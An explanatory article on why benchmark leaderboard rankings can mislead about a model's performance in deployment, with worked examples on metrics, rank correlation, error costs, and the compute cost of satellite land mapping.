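# Why benchmark leaderboard rankings can mislead about performance in deployment

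## What a leaderboard measures and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed dataset and scoring rule that researchers use to compare machine-learning models. A leaderboard publicly ranks those models by score. People who need a model for practical work, such as mapping crops from satellite images or identifying animals in photographs, often choose one from near the top of a leaderboard. This works if the benchmark resembles the work closely enough. However, deployment, which means using a model on new data to produce results that people rely on, can involve different data from the benchmark and often has requirements that no benchmark score includes.

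### How a benchmark works

Suppose a research group has 5,000 pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes, and experts have labelled each picture with a species. The group randomly assigns 4,000 pictures to training and 1,000 to testing. Model builders fit their models to the training pictures by adjusting each model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels. Each model then predicts a species for every test picture. A metric combines its correct and incorrect predictions into one score, and the leaderboard ranks the models by this score.

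Ranking learning algorithms by how well their trained models did on test data became common in the late 1980s. David Aha, then a graduate student, set up the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets that researchers could use for these rankings, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out conditions under which a test score is a fair estimate of a model's average performance on new data. The test data must be independent of the model, so its builders must not train on them. The test examples must be independent draws from the same population as the new data, and there must be enough of them. For example, with 1,000 test images and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about one percentage point, so a half-point lead is weak evidence that one model is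 more accurate than another.

Data in deployment often come from a different population than the test data. A random split puts pictures from the same camera, sometimes of the same bush on the same afternoon, in both the training and the test data. The test score then estimates how the model would do on more pictures from those cameras. A park that puts its cameras in another valley faces distribution shift, which is a difference between the training or test data and the data in use.

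### The usual metrics

Suppose the 1,000 test pictures show 900 deer, 80 foxes and 20 lynx. A model labels 910 pictures as deer (890 correctly), 80 as fox (64 correctly) and 10 as lynx (6 correctly).

| Metric | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that are right | (890 + 64 + 6) / 1,000 = 96% |
| Precision | Of the pictures with the predicted label "lynx", the share that show a lynx | 6 / 10 = 0.60 |
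| Recall | Of the pictures that show a lynx, the share with the predicted label "lynx" | 6 / 20 = 0.30 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R) | 2 × 0.60 × 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.40 |
| Macro-F1 | Plain average of F1 over the classes | (0.98 + 0.80 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.73 |
| Mean average precision | Average precision for each class, averaged over the classes | 0.83 for lynx and 0.97 for foxes give 0.90 |

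Mean average precision scores an ordering, such as pictures sorted by the model's confidence that they show a lynx. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) defines average precision as the mean of the precision values at the rank of each true lynx. If the only two lynx pictures rank first and third, the precision is 1/1 at the first rank and 2/3 at the third, so the average precision is 0.83.

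The model in the example has 96% accuracy but misses 14 of the 20 lynx. Its macro-F1 is lower than its accuracy because macro-F1 gives the rare lynx class as much weight as the common deer class. A program that answered "deer" every time would have 90% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.32.

Accuracy also depends on how common each class is. Suppose the model is used in a place where half the pictures show deer, a quarter foxes and a quarter lynx, and it recognises each species as well as before. Its accuracy falls from 96% to 77%. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection*, recommends reporting recall for each class because those figures can carry over to data with a different mix of classes, provided nothing else about the data changes.

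The same metric name can refer to different formulas. Opitz found two in use under the name macro-F1. One averages the F1 of each class, as in the table, and the other takes the harmonic mean of average precision over classes and average recall over classes. In the lynx example they give 0.73 and 0.74, but the difference can reach 0.5. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) describe a worse case in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*. A well-known 2018 competition on outlining cells introduced a "mean average precision" whose "precision" also counted missed objects as errors, and later papers copied the name. For the lynx, that formula gives 6 / (6 + 4 + 14) = 0.25, while ordinary precision is 0.60.

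Organisers also don't always choose a metric with a use in mind. Reinke and colleagues asked the organisers of 138 image-analysis competitions why they had chosen their metrics, and in 24% of cases the reason was common practice. Opitz read 42 overview papers from SemEval, a yearly series of language-technology competitions, and found that 73.8% gave either no argument for the metric or only a stock phrase such as "as is standard".

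### Two jobs with the same metric

Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024), in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, argue that a small set of standard metrics cannot serve every application. They contrast "methods-driven" research, where algorithms compete on standard datasets, with "application-driven" research, which starts from a practical problem and the people who have it. Their main example compares land-cover mapping, which assigns a type such as forest or cropland to each piece of ground in a satellite image, with animal identification, which names the species in a photograph. Benchmarks treat both as image classification and score them by accuracy or something close to it.

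The users need different things, though. A land-cover model has to run over very large areas, often on limited computing infrastructure, so the amount of computation each prediction takes matters alongside its accuracy. Ecologists who identify animals usually put the predictions into a further statistical model, for example of where a species lives, so they need to know how uncertain each prediction is. Two models might both be right on 96% of pictures, but one reports 99% confidence in every answer, while the other reports low confidence in most of the answers it gets wrong. The ecologist can send the second model's doubtful pictures to a human expert, an advantage that an accuracy score doesn't measure.

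Rolnick and colleagues add that random splits can drastically overestimate a model's performance in regions or conditions absent from the training data. They prefer to test on whole blocks of space or time held out from training.

This is a convincing account of what a score can omit, but it is weaker evidence that the omission changes which model is best. The paper's most striking claim is that in many remote-sensing problems a random forest, an older, simple method that combines many decision trees, is more effective than Vision Transformers, a family of large neural networks. The only work it cites there is the paper that introduced Vision Transformers, so the claim is best read as a report of the authors' experience.

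Wagstaff (2012), in *Machine Learning that Matters*, made much of the same case twelve years earlier. An accuracy of 80% might be good enough for sorting irises, but 99% might be too low for deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat. Wagstaff called accuracy, F1 and similar measures "abstract" because they leave out the details of the problem. This makes numbers from different fields look comparable, even though a gain of a few points can be worth a great deal in one field and nothing in another. The paper also surveyed 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning. Of these, 148 included experiments, but only one interpreted its results in terms of the field the data came from. The survey covers only what researchers reported, so it doesn't show whether their rankings would have held up in use.

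Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, make the argument in economic terms, treating the leaderboard and the practitioner as consumers that get different benefits from the same language model. A very inefficient model is worth less to the practitioner, who has to pay to run it, but its inefficiency doesn't reduce its value to the leaderboard. They recommend publishing model size, energy efficiency and response time next to the score.

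### Lower scores, changed orders and wrong metrics

Critics of leaderboards tend to mix up three problems: a model may do worse in use than on the benchmark, two models may rank in the opposite order in use, and the metric may measure something other than what the user wants.

The invented table below gives the accuracy, in percent, of five models on a benchmark and in two regions where someone might use them.

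| Model | Benchmark | Northern region | Southern region |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 78 | 84 |
| B | 90 | 75 | 88 |
| C | 87 | 71 | 82 |
| D | 85 | 70 | 75 |
| E | 80 | 62 | 77 |

In the north, every model loses at least 14 points, and the order stays the same. A user who chose model A from the leaderboard gets 78% accuracy instead of 92%, but no other model on the list would have done better. In the south, no model loses more than 10 points, but B overtakes A, so a user who chose A gets 4 points less accuracy than they would have with B. The leaderboard therefore leads to the wrong choice only in the south, where accuracy drops less but the top model changes.

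The drop in the north still matters for deciding whether to use any of these models at all. If the work needs 85%, the leaderboard is misleading on that question even though its top model is the best candidate. Freiesleben and Zezulka also separate the inference that a score or rank carries over to other data from the further inference that a decision based on it suits a given purpose. The second inference requires, among other things, that the score reflect what the user values. They judge that, for image classification, rankings are safer to carry over than scores.

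A leaderboard's metric can be the wrong one for a user even when the data stay the same. In the earlier example, a model labelled 10 pictures as lynx when there were 20. Suppose a rival labels 20 pictures as lynx and gets 7 right. Its F1 for lynx is 0.35, below the first model's 0.40, but its count of lynx pictures is exactly right because the 13 pictures it wrongly labelled as lynx offset the 13 lynx pictures it missed. A user who wants the count should be given an application metric, which measures error in the quantity the user wants, in this case the count. By that measure, the rival does better on these pictures despite its lower F1. The user would have to check whether its errors also balance on other pictures.

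*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviews 107 survey papers on how machine-learning evaluations fail, and separates failures of the dataset from failures of the metric. In machine translation, for example, many researchers regard human judgement as the best measure of quality, but it is slow and expensive, so they commonly use BLEU, an automatic score, instead. Human judges have sometimes ranked translations differently from BLEU. A substitute metric leads to a bad choice only if it ranks the models in a different order from the measure it replaces, so it helps to quantify how much two rankings differ.

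### Putting a number on a change of order

Rank correlation measures the agreement between two orderings, from −1 for exact opposites to 1 for identical orders. Two versions are common.

Spearman's rho works from the distance each model moves. Write d for the difference between a model's two ranks and n for the number of models. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Models A to E rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the benchmark and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in the southern region. Four models move by one place, so Σd² = 4 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

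Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five models make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. In the south, two pairs reverse, A with B and D with E, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. In the north, both coefficients are 1.

Tau converts directly into a share of reversed pairs. If R of P pairs reverse and there are no ties, the other P − R agree, so

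τ = ((P − R) − R) / P = 1 − 2R/P, and therefore R/P = (1 − τ)/2.

For the south, that gives (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2, or 2 pairs out of 10. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) uses the same conversion for model rankings. When a paper reports a tau of 0.6, the benchmark puts two randomly chosen models in the right order four times out of five, which is better than the number may suggest. A tau of 0 means that half the pairs reverse, which is no better than guessing. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes an adjusted version, tau-b, for rankings with ties, where the conversion is not exact.

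A real example with five systems comes from a 2017 SemEval competition, whose results Opitz reprints. Teams classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and the organisers ranked them by macro recall, the average of recall over the three classes. The systems in third to seventh place had macro recalls of 67.6, 67.4, 66.9, 65.9 and 64.9, and their accuracies, in the same order, were 66.1, 65.2, 66.4, 64.8 and 63.3. Ranking the same predictions by accuracy moves the fifth-placed system to the top of the five. Two of the ten pairs reverse, so tau is again 0.6. Rho is 0.7 this time, because one system moves two places and rho squares the distance. The five systems lie within about three points of each other on either metric, and small gaps like these are the easiest to reverse.

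Tau is usually easier to interpret because a user choosing between models cares about reversed pairs. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026), which compares forecasts of particulate air pollution, prefers tau for this reason. Neither coefficient shows where in the list the reversals are. Among five models, swapping the top two gives τ = 0.8, and so does swapping the bottom two, but only swapping the top two affects someone who picks the top-ranked model.

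A rank correlation over very few models also needs care. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its rankings of language models with those from HELM, a public evaluation project, on the same benchmarks. The mean correlation (rho) was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but 0.25 on four others, probably because the two projects prompted the models differently and the scoring on those four accepted only exactly matching answers. However, only three models appear in both sets of results. With three models and no ties, rho can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two adjacent models in one of two identical rankings lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

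### Why people use benchmarks all the same

Once the labelled data exist, scoring another model on a benchmark takes some computing time, whereas a field trial may need months of work and experts to check the results. Nobody can run a field trial of every available model, and a leaderboard is a quick way to narrow hundreds of candidates to a few.

Benchmarks also give people who disagree a common measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace their modern form to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had funded ambitious artificial-intelligence projects but could not tell whether they were making progress. In the late 1980s it moved to specific problems with public training data and unseen test data so that it could compare results from different groups. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most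 of the standard criticisms of benchmarks but still credits them with driving the field's progress.

Leaderboard comparisons also depend on repeatability. Wagstaff argued in 2012 that shared datasets should allow direct comparisons but in practice did not, because researchers used different splits, settings and metrics on the same data. This is now less of a problem. *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) describes fields where data, code and scoring are all public, and where a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. But some inconsistencies remain. Liao and colleagues report that unstated settings in the calculation of BLEU can shift a translation score by as much as 1.8 points, while the top two systems on one leaderboard were 0.14 points apart on the same scale.

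## Deciding what the application needs before reading the ranking

A leaderboard can cut hundreds of candidates to a few, but which few to keep depends on the job. A user therefore needs success criteria, which state what the application needs from the model in enough detail to check. For example, a user can test on labelled pictures whether a model "finds at least 80% of the lynx pictures and sends the ranger no more than ten false alarms a week", but "accurate identification of lynx" is too vague to test. Writing the criteria down before reading the ranking is safer, because a user who already has a favourite can easily settle on criteria that it meets.

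### Who acts, and what an error costs

Most criteria depend on how the model's output will be used. If a ranger drives out to check every alarm, each false alarm wastes an afternoon. One false detection hardly matters to an ecologist counting lynx in a season's pictures, but if the model misses more lynx this year than last, the totals will show a decline that never happened.

Sometimes a model's output goes to another program. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) tested cascades, in which a weaker language model answers first and passes a question to a stronger one when it is unsure. On hard mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 405B did worse by itself than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but it was the better first stage because it was better at recognising its own wrong answers. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers, which may have biased the results slightly in its favour.

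Zellinger and Thomson price each error at what the organisation using the model would pay to avoid it. For medical diagnosis, they estimate this from malpractice suits. A suit costs about $500,000, and two-thirds of suits follow a genuine error. Doctors face roughly one suit per 100,000 diagnoses, and about one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The chance that an error leads to a suit is then (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100), or 1 in 1,500, so an error costs the doctor or hospital about $333. A patient whose cancer goes unnoticed loses far more, and the estimate counts that loss only if the patient sues, so anyone who prices errors has to decide whose costs to include.

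Other requirements are limits that a model either meets or doesn't. *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World* (Butsko, Van Tricht and colleagues, 2025) advises developers of satellite mapping systems to define their evaluation criteria, input data and computing resources before they choose a model. A model built for images with 10-metre pixels is a poor choice for assessing damage to single buildings, however well it scores. Users of WorldCereal, a crop-mapping system, retrain its model on machines without graphics processors, so it has to run well on an ordinary processor. If the law bars a hospital from sending patient records outside its own network, the hospital can't use a model that runs only on the developer's servers.

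Limits on budget and response time are often less strict than they look. A team can check by asking what would happen if it went slightly over the limit. If it would rent another machine for $200 a month, it can weigh that cost against other things.

### Single alerts at sea, yearly totals on land

Butsko and colleagues contrast two satellite systems with different needs. Skylight, a free service from the Allen Institute for AI, reports ships to organisations that police illegal fishing. Global Forest Watch publishes a yearly map of tree cover loss, which people mostly use to add up the loss over a region.

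Skylight's users act on single detections. Beukema, Bastani and colleagues, who built its models, explain in *Satellite Imagery and AI* (2023) that these users can't spare fuel to chase ships that aren't there. After hearing from them, the team put precision ahead of recall wherever the two conflict. One model finds ships by their lights at night, and moonlit cloud can look like a lit ship. The team therefore drops every detection under cloud, even though this loses some real ships. A revised version of the paper reports 95,764 detections from this service in one week of April 2025. At that volume, each percentage point of precision lost means about 960 more false detections a week.

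Speed also matters, but what matters to the user is the total time from satellite pass to detection. A detection arrives 1.5 to 5 hours after the satellite passes, and most of that time is spent getting the image to the ground. A model that saves a few seconds per image therefore barely helps a patrol boat, though Beukema and colleagues still value efficiency because it reduces the compute needed for frequent retraining. They have no single metric for deciding when a model is ready. They first compute F1 on held-out images where they have them, and then maritime experts watch the model work on live data for months.

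False and missed loss can cancel out in the forest map's total. If the map misses a share *m* of the real loss and a share *f* of the mapped loss is false, the mapped total is (1 − *m*)/(1 − *f*) times the real total. The table applies this formula to error rates from Global Forest Watch's *How accurate is accurate enough?* (2015), which reports one accuracy study for the world and another for the tropics.

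| Area | Mapped loss that is false | Real loss missed | Mapped total compared with real total |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 13.0% | 12.2% | 1% too high |
| South and Southeast Asia | 8% | 14% | 7% too low |
| Latin America | 4% | 17% | 14% too low |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4% | 48% | 46% too low |

Only 4% of the map's loss marks in sub-Saharan Africa are false, so a patrol visiting marked places would find the map more reliable there than in the world as a whole. But a ministry that used the map to total the area lost there would get a figure almost half too low, probably because clearings in the region tend to be small and the map often misses their blurred edges. Statisticians can correct such totals with a sample of checked points.

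Annual totals are also comparable only if they are measured the same way each year. *Assessing Trends in Tree Cover Loss Over 20 Years of Data* (Weisse and Potapov, 2021) reports that a new satellite and better algorithms made the map more sensitive from 2013 onwards, and again from 2015. The newer maps are better, but part of any rise across those dates may come from the change in method. A user who wants a long trend might do better with a less accurate model that never changed. Global Forest Watch suggests using three-year averages to smooth out differences between years, and warns against precise measurements of small areas without local checks.

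A map can be perfectly accurate and still not measure what an application needs. Global Forest Watch (2026) found that loss of primary forest in the Brazilian Amazon, excluding fires, fell by 41% between 2024 and 2025, while PRODES, the Brazilian government's monitoring system, reported a 12% fall in deforestation. PRODES counts only clear-cuts larger than 6.25 hectares and runs from August to July, whereas Global Forest Watch counts any loss above 0.09 hectares in the calendar year. Patch size explains little of the gap, since Global Forest Watch's figure is still 39% when only patches of at least 6.25 hectares are counted. An official who must report deforestation by the government's definition needs a model that uses that definition.

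One organisation can serve both kinds of use. Global Forest Watch, which became Global Nature Watch in September 2026 according to the World Resources Institute's *Global Forest Watch Becomes Global Nature Watch* (2026), also offers weekly deforestation alerts, whose users have needs much like Skylight's. Skylight's *Ai2 and Global Fishing Watch unite* reports that its night-time detections have appeared on Global Fishing Watch's public map since March 2026. Global Fishing Watch is a separate organisation that wants to map all human activity at sea, and a missed ship probably matters more for that purpose than for a patrol.

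### A worked example: two detectors and 10,000 pictures

Suppose a reserve has 10,000 test pictures, of which 100 show a rare species. Two models look for it.

| | Animals found | Animals missed | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 for the species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 20 | 99.40% | 0.67 |
| Model B | 90 | 10 | 99 | 98.91% | 0.62 |
| Always "absent" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.00% | 0 |

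Model A leads on both metrics. By accuracy, model B even loses to a program that never reports the animal at all.

Now let a miss cost *m* and a false alarm cost *f*. Model A's errors cost 40*m* + 20*f* and model B's cost 10*m* + 99*f*. Model B is cheaper when

10*m* + 99*f* < 40*m* + 20*f*, so 79*f* < 30*m*, so *m*/*f* > 79/30 ≈ 2.6.

Switching from A to B finds 30 more animals but also raises 79 more false alarms. The switch is worth it if a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. For a reserve trying to protect the last few animals of a species, a miss could easily be a hundred times as bad as a glance at an empty picture.

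Ranking by accuracy is suitable only for someone with *m* = *f*. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, make the general point that for two-class problems, ranking by accuracy is the same as ranking by total harm when both kinds of error are equally harmful. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of them, ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness), accuracy was the most common metric for such problems, appearing in more than half the papers.

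If a person checks every picture that the model flags, correct alarms take time as well as false ones. Model A flags 80 pictures and model B flags 189, so B needs 109 more checks to find 30 more animals. Counting all of these checks, not just the false alarms, raises the break-even ratio to 109/30, or about 3.6 checks per miss.

The break-even ratio also depends on how rare the animal is. Suppose the species appears in only 10 of 10,000 pictures from the reserve's own cameras, and each model keeps its benchmark recall and its rate of false alarms on other pictures. Model B then finds three more of those 10 pictures than A but raises about 80 more false alarms, so a miss has to be about 27 times as bad as a false alarm before B is the better choice. A user who takes the ratio from a benchmark where the species is ten times as common could pick the wrong model.

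With only 100 animals in the test, sampling error matters too. If the two models' errors are independent, a 95% interval for the original break-even ratio runs from about 1.7 to 4.2. A reserve that considers one miss as bad as three false alarms therefore can't reliably tell from this test which model suits it better.

The comparison may also reflect the models' alarm thresholds more than the models themselves. Most detectors estimate the probability that a picture contains an animal and raise an alarm when it exceeds some threshold. Let *p* be that probability, *m* the cost of a miss and *f* the cost of a false alarm. If the probabilities are right, an alarm is worth raising when the expected cost of staying silent, *pm*, exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm, (1 − *p*)*f*. That gives a threshold of *f*/(*f* + *m*), or about 17% when a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm.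 With a lower threshold, model A might find 90 animals too. Before comparing the models, the user should set each one's threshold to suit the costs, using pictures kept apart from the test.

### When a leaderboard's order matches the user's

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat the leaderboard and the practitioner as consumers of models, and call the benefit each gets from a model its utility. The leaderboard's utility depends only on the model's rank, while the practitioner's depends on factors such as accuracy, running cost and performance on unfamiliar data. Their utility functions should be identical if they have the same priorities, but the leaderboard is a worse guide for the practitioner the more their priorities differ.

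A user can trust the ranking even if their utility function isn't identical to the leaderboard's scoring function. If the user's utility depends only on the benchmark score and rises with it, linearly or not, the order is the same. It is also the same if the user values other things too, as long as the higher-scoring models are at least as good at them. Otherwise, each lead in score has to be worth more to the user than whatever the leading model does worse. All of this assumes that the models keep their order on the user's own data.

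A leading model might be right on 92% of pictures at 5 cents each, while a rival is right on 90% at 1 cent each. For every 100 pictures, the leader makes two fewer errors and costs $4 more. It is the better choice if each error costs the user more than $2. If errors cost less than that, the ranking is misleading because the rival is the better choice.

How many users fall on each side depends on the field. Zellinger and Thomson compared six language models from 2024 and 2025 on 500 hard mathematics questions. The three reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. According to the paper's results, if delay costs nothing, they were the better buy once an error cost more than 20 cents (the paper's summary says one cent). Zellinger and Thomson conclude that people who automate meaningful human work should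 usually use the most powerful model. For those users, the accuracy ranking is a good guide. The conclusion excludes tasks such as processing huge numbers of database records, and mapping a continent pixel by pixel is closer to those tasks.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky add that a ranking can affect which models get built. If simple models reach 78% and 81% on a task and the leader reaches 92%, a lightweight model that reaches 85% gains its builder little on the leaderboard, even if many people would use it. They also mention DistilBERT, which is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT, the language model it imitates, and keeps 97% of its performance. People evidently build such models anyway, so the effect is only partial.

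### Limits first, or one weighted score

A user with several criteria can reject every model that breaks a limit and rank the rest by accuracy or cost. Alternatively, the user can combine all the criteria in one weighted score and choose the model with the best total.

Rejecting models that fail essential requirements before scoring the rest is easy to explain and audit, and it saves the user from testing models they could never deploy. It also prevents trade-offs on those requirements. With a weighted score, a model that is illegal to use in the application could still rank first if its price were low enough.

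A fixed limit on latency or cost excludes models that barely miss it and ignores how far below it the others fall. With a cut-off at 200 milliseconds, a model that takes 201 is excluded even if it makes half as many errors as any other, so a small timing error can change which model is chosen. Under a budget of $1,000 a month, a model that costs $990 beats one that costs $10 if it is a tenth of a point more accurate. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that researchers favor fixed budgets because of habits in the IT industry.

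A weighted score deals with both problems if the weights mean something. Zellinger and Thomson convert each factor to dollars. The cost of a query is its running cost, plus the delay times a price per second, plus the price of an error if the answer is wrong, plus another price if the model declines to answer. The user picks the model with the lowest average cost per query.

Scores without natural units are easier to get wrong. Suppose one model has 90% accuracy and costs $10, another has 85% and costs $4, and a third has 80% and costs $12. A common method rescales each criterion so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages the results. The first model scores 0.63 and the second wins with 0.75. Now add a fourth model that is worse than the first two on both criteria, with 80% accuracy and a cost of $40. The gap between $4 and $10 shrinks on the new scale, and the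 first model wins with 0.92 to 0.75, although neither model has changed.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) avoids weights by dividing the cost of an attempt by the share of attempts that succeed. A model that costs one cent per attempt and is right half the time costs two cents per correct answer. Zellinger and Thomson object that this in effect sets the same price of error for every use. They also point out that repeating a question doesn't reliably produce a right answer. *Cost-of-Pass* notes that a majority vote over many answers can look much better when measured by waiting time instead of money, because the model can generate the answers in parallel.

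A weighted sum has a further blind spot, which shows up with three models that answer questions:

- a slow one that takes 10 seconds and gets 2% wrong
- a fast one that takes 2 seconds and gets 10% wrong
- a middling one that takes 7 seconds and gets 7% wrong

Suppose a slow model has a 2% error rate and takes 10 seconds, a fast one has a 10% error rate and takes 2 seconds, and a middling one has a 7% error rate and takes 7 seconds. If each percentage point of error has weight *w* and each second has weight 1 − *w*, their totals are 10 − 8*w*, 2 + 8*w* and 7, where lower is better. For any *w* from 0 to 1, either the slow or the fast model has a total of 6 or less, so the middling one never wins. But if nobody will wait more than eight seconds, the middling model is the right choice, because the slow one takes too long and the fast one makes more errors.

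Zellinger and Thomson don't think this matters much for language models, because a user can split questions at random between two models. Sending half to the slow model and half to the fast one gives an average of 6% errors and 6 seconds per answer, which beats the middling model on both. But half the people asking still wait 10 seconds, so this works only when the limit applies to the average rather than to every answer.

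It makes sense to set limits for requirements that are truly absolute and weights for everything else. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest something similar for leaderboards, an interface where users set their own weights and filter out models that fail their criteria.

### Testing a choice when the costs are uncertain

Few users, however, can say what an error costs them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking users how much they would pay for a specific improvement, such as cutting the response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds. Another option is to infer the cost from the models people use, but usage figures are seldom public, and people may have chosen without knowing the alternatives.

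Often the user doesn't need an exact cost. It is enough to know whether the choice changes within the plausible range. Here are the total costs of the two detectors, with one false alarm as the unit:

| Cost of a miss | Model A | Model B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 109 | A |
| 2 | 100 | 119 | A |
| 3 | 140 | 129 | B |
| 5 | 220 | 149 | B |
| 10 | 420 | 199 | B |

A reserve that considers one miss as bad as 5 to 50 false alarms should choose model B without further discussion. If the range is 1 to 10, either model could be better. Wrongly choosing B adds at most 49 units of loss compared with A, while wrongly choosing A can add 221 compared with B. A reserve that wants to avoid the larger possible loss should choose B.

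Zellinger and Thomson draw up the same kind of table for language models. Errors cost from $0.0001 to $10,000 each, and delay costs from nothing to $10 a minute. Three of the six models account for the vast majority of wins across these combinations. Reasoning models generally win when an error costs more than $10 and delay costs up to $5 a minute, but when delay costs $10 a minute, an error has to cost about $100 for them to win.

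Flores and colleagues average the harm from a model's errors over a range of assumptions about how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and they show that the choice of range can change the ranking. Their example is tamoxifen, which doctors offer to women whose risk of breast cancer is above some threshold. Published thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%. By the formula *f*/(*f* + *m*), these imply that failing to treat a woman who will develop cancer is between 59 and 32 times as bad as treating one who won't. Flores and colleagues compared four risk models by log loss, a score for predicted probabilities where lower is better. Averaged over all possible thresholds, one model came last with 0.193, against 0.155 for the best. Between 1.66% and 3% the same model came first, with 0.0123 against 0.0153 for the other three, and it stayed first under moderate changes to the range. This is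 a single dataset, and they had adjusted that model for a threshold of 2%, so its success near 2% is not very surprising. Still, a doctor who chose by the usual overall score would have rejected the best model for this decision.

A range doesn't determine whose priorities should count. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer, where patients who all want to survive may disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. If the same model ranks first under all their preferences, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If the top model changes, the table shows which trade-off to ask about. The reserve could ask its rangers whether they would rather chase three false alarms than miss one animal.

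## Counting cost and scale: mapping land from satellite images

A reserve with 10,000 camera-trap pictures can run almost any model on them, but an agency mapping a continent's crops needs a prediction for every 10-metre square of ground, which can mean hundreds of billions of predictions. At that scale, the cost per prediction can limit which models the agency can use.

Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Mission Critical*, argue that methods built for photographs often suit satellite data badly because the two kinds of data differ so much. A photograph has three colour channels. Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission, records 13 bands, some of them infrared, and its sister mission Sentinel-1 adds radar, which works through cloud. The satellites also return to the same field every few days. Wheat and maize can look alike in a single image, but they green up and ripen in different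 months, so a year of images separates them much better. A typical photograph model takes one three-channel picture, so using it on satellite data means discarding the other bands and dates.

The archives are also enormous. In January 2024 the European archive held 66 petabytes of Sentinel data, about 440,000 times the size of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs. At 10 metres per pixel, the world's land covers nearly 1.5 trillion pixels, and some users, such as those who monitor deforestation, need new predictions more than once a week. Many people who need these maps, especially in low-income countries, have few computers and slow or expensive internet connections. Labels are scarce too, because someone often has to visit a field to find out what grows there.

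Large models may also be unnecessary for some of this work. Whether a pixel shows forest or water depends mostly on that pixel and its close neighbours, but many image models combine information from a wide area. Rolf and colleagues cite a land-cover model that achieved state-of-the-art results with a design nearly 100 times smaller than standard ones. *Mission Critical* is a position paper, so its examples support its case and don't show how often a small specialised model beats a large general one. The argument about cost is easier to check because it is mostly arithmetic.

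### What a map of the world costs

Butsko and colleagues compare the computing needs of three foundation models, which are pretrained on broad data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. The unit is the multiply-add, an operation that multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. For one pixel with 12 monthly observations, Presto needs 38.37 million multiply-adds, Galileo-Nano 89.40 million and AnySat 889.94 million.

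A square kilometre contains 100 × 100 = 10,000 pixels at 10 metres, so 130 million square kilometres, roughly the world's land without Antarctica, contain 1.3 trillion. Presto therefore needs

1.3 trillion × 38.37 million ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ multiply-adds.

A machine that does 100 billion operations a second would take 5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 16 years. The table gives the same calculation for the other models and for a country of 41,000 square kilometres, about the size of Switzerland. The machine's speed and its price of 10 cents an hour are assumptions.

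| Model | World map | Cost of world map | Country map on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presto | 16 machine-years | $14,000 | 2 days |
| Galileo-Nano | 37 machine-years | $32,000 | 4 days |
| AnySat | 367 machine-years | $321,000 | 42 days |

A faster machine would shorten all of these times by the same factor, and AnySat would still need 23 times as much computation as Presto. How much this matters depends on the user. A space agency could probably find $321,000 for a single world map if the map were clearly better. A new map every month would cost about $3.9 million a year with AnySat and $166,000 with Presto. A ministry with one computer could make a national map with Presto over a weekend and correct any mistakes the week after, while each attempt with AnySat would take six weeks.

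The sum leaves out the cost of getting the data. If each pixel has ten optical bands and two radar bands for each of 12 months, at two bytes per value, data for the world's land takes up about 370 terabytes and needs about five weeks to transfer at one gigabit per second. Before that, someone has to turn the raw images into clean monthly ones and store them. These costs are much the same for every model that uses the same data, so including them reduces the ratio between the models' total costs. If preparing the data costs as much as 20 machine-years of computing, AnySat's total is 11 times Presto's instead of 23 times.

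Retraining usually adds to the advantage of small models. Butsko and colleagues mention that SatMAE's developers used clusters of four to eight graphics processors to fine-tune their large satellite model, that is, to train it further on labels for a new task. *Lightweight, Pre-trained Transformers for Remote Sensing Timeseries* (2023) reports fine-tuning Presto for one task in under six minutes on the ordinary processor of a 2017 laptop.

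Counts of multiply-adds are also only a rough guide to running time, since a processor can spend much of its time waiting for data. For some models, the count depends on the user's settings. Galileo, a family of models that Tseng, Fuller and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Global and Local Features in Pretrained Remote Sensing Models*, divides an image into square patches whose size the user can choose. Doubling the side of each patch cuts the number of patches to a quarter, with some loss of accuracy.

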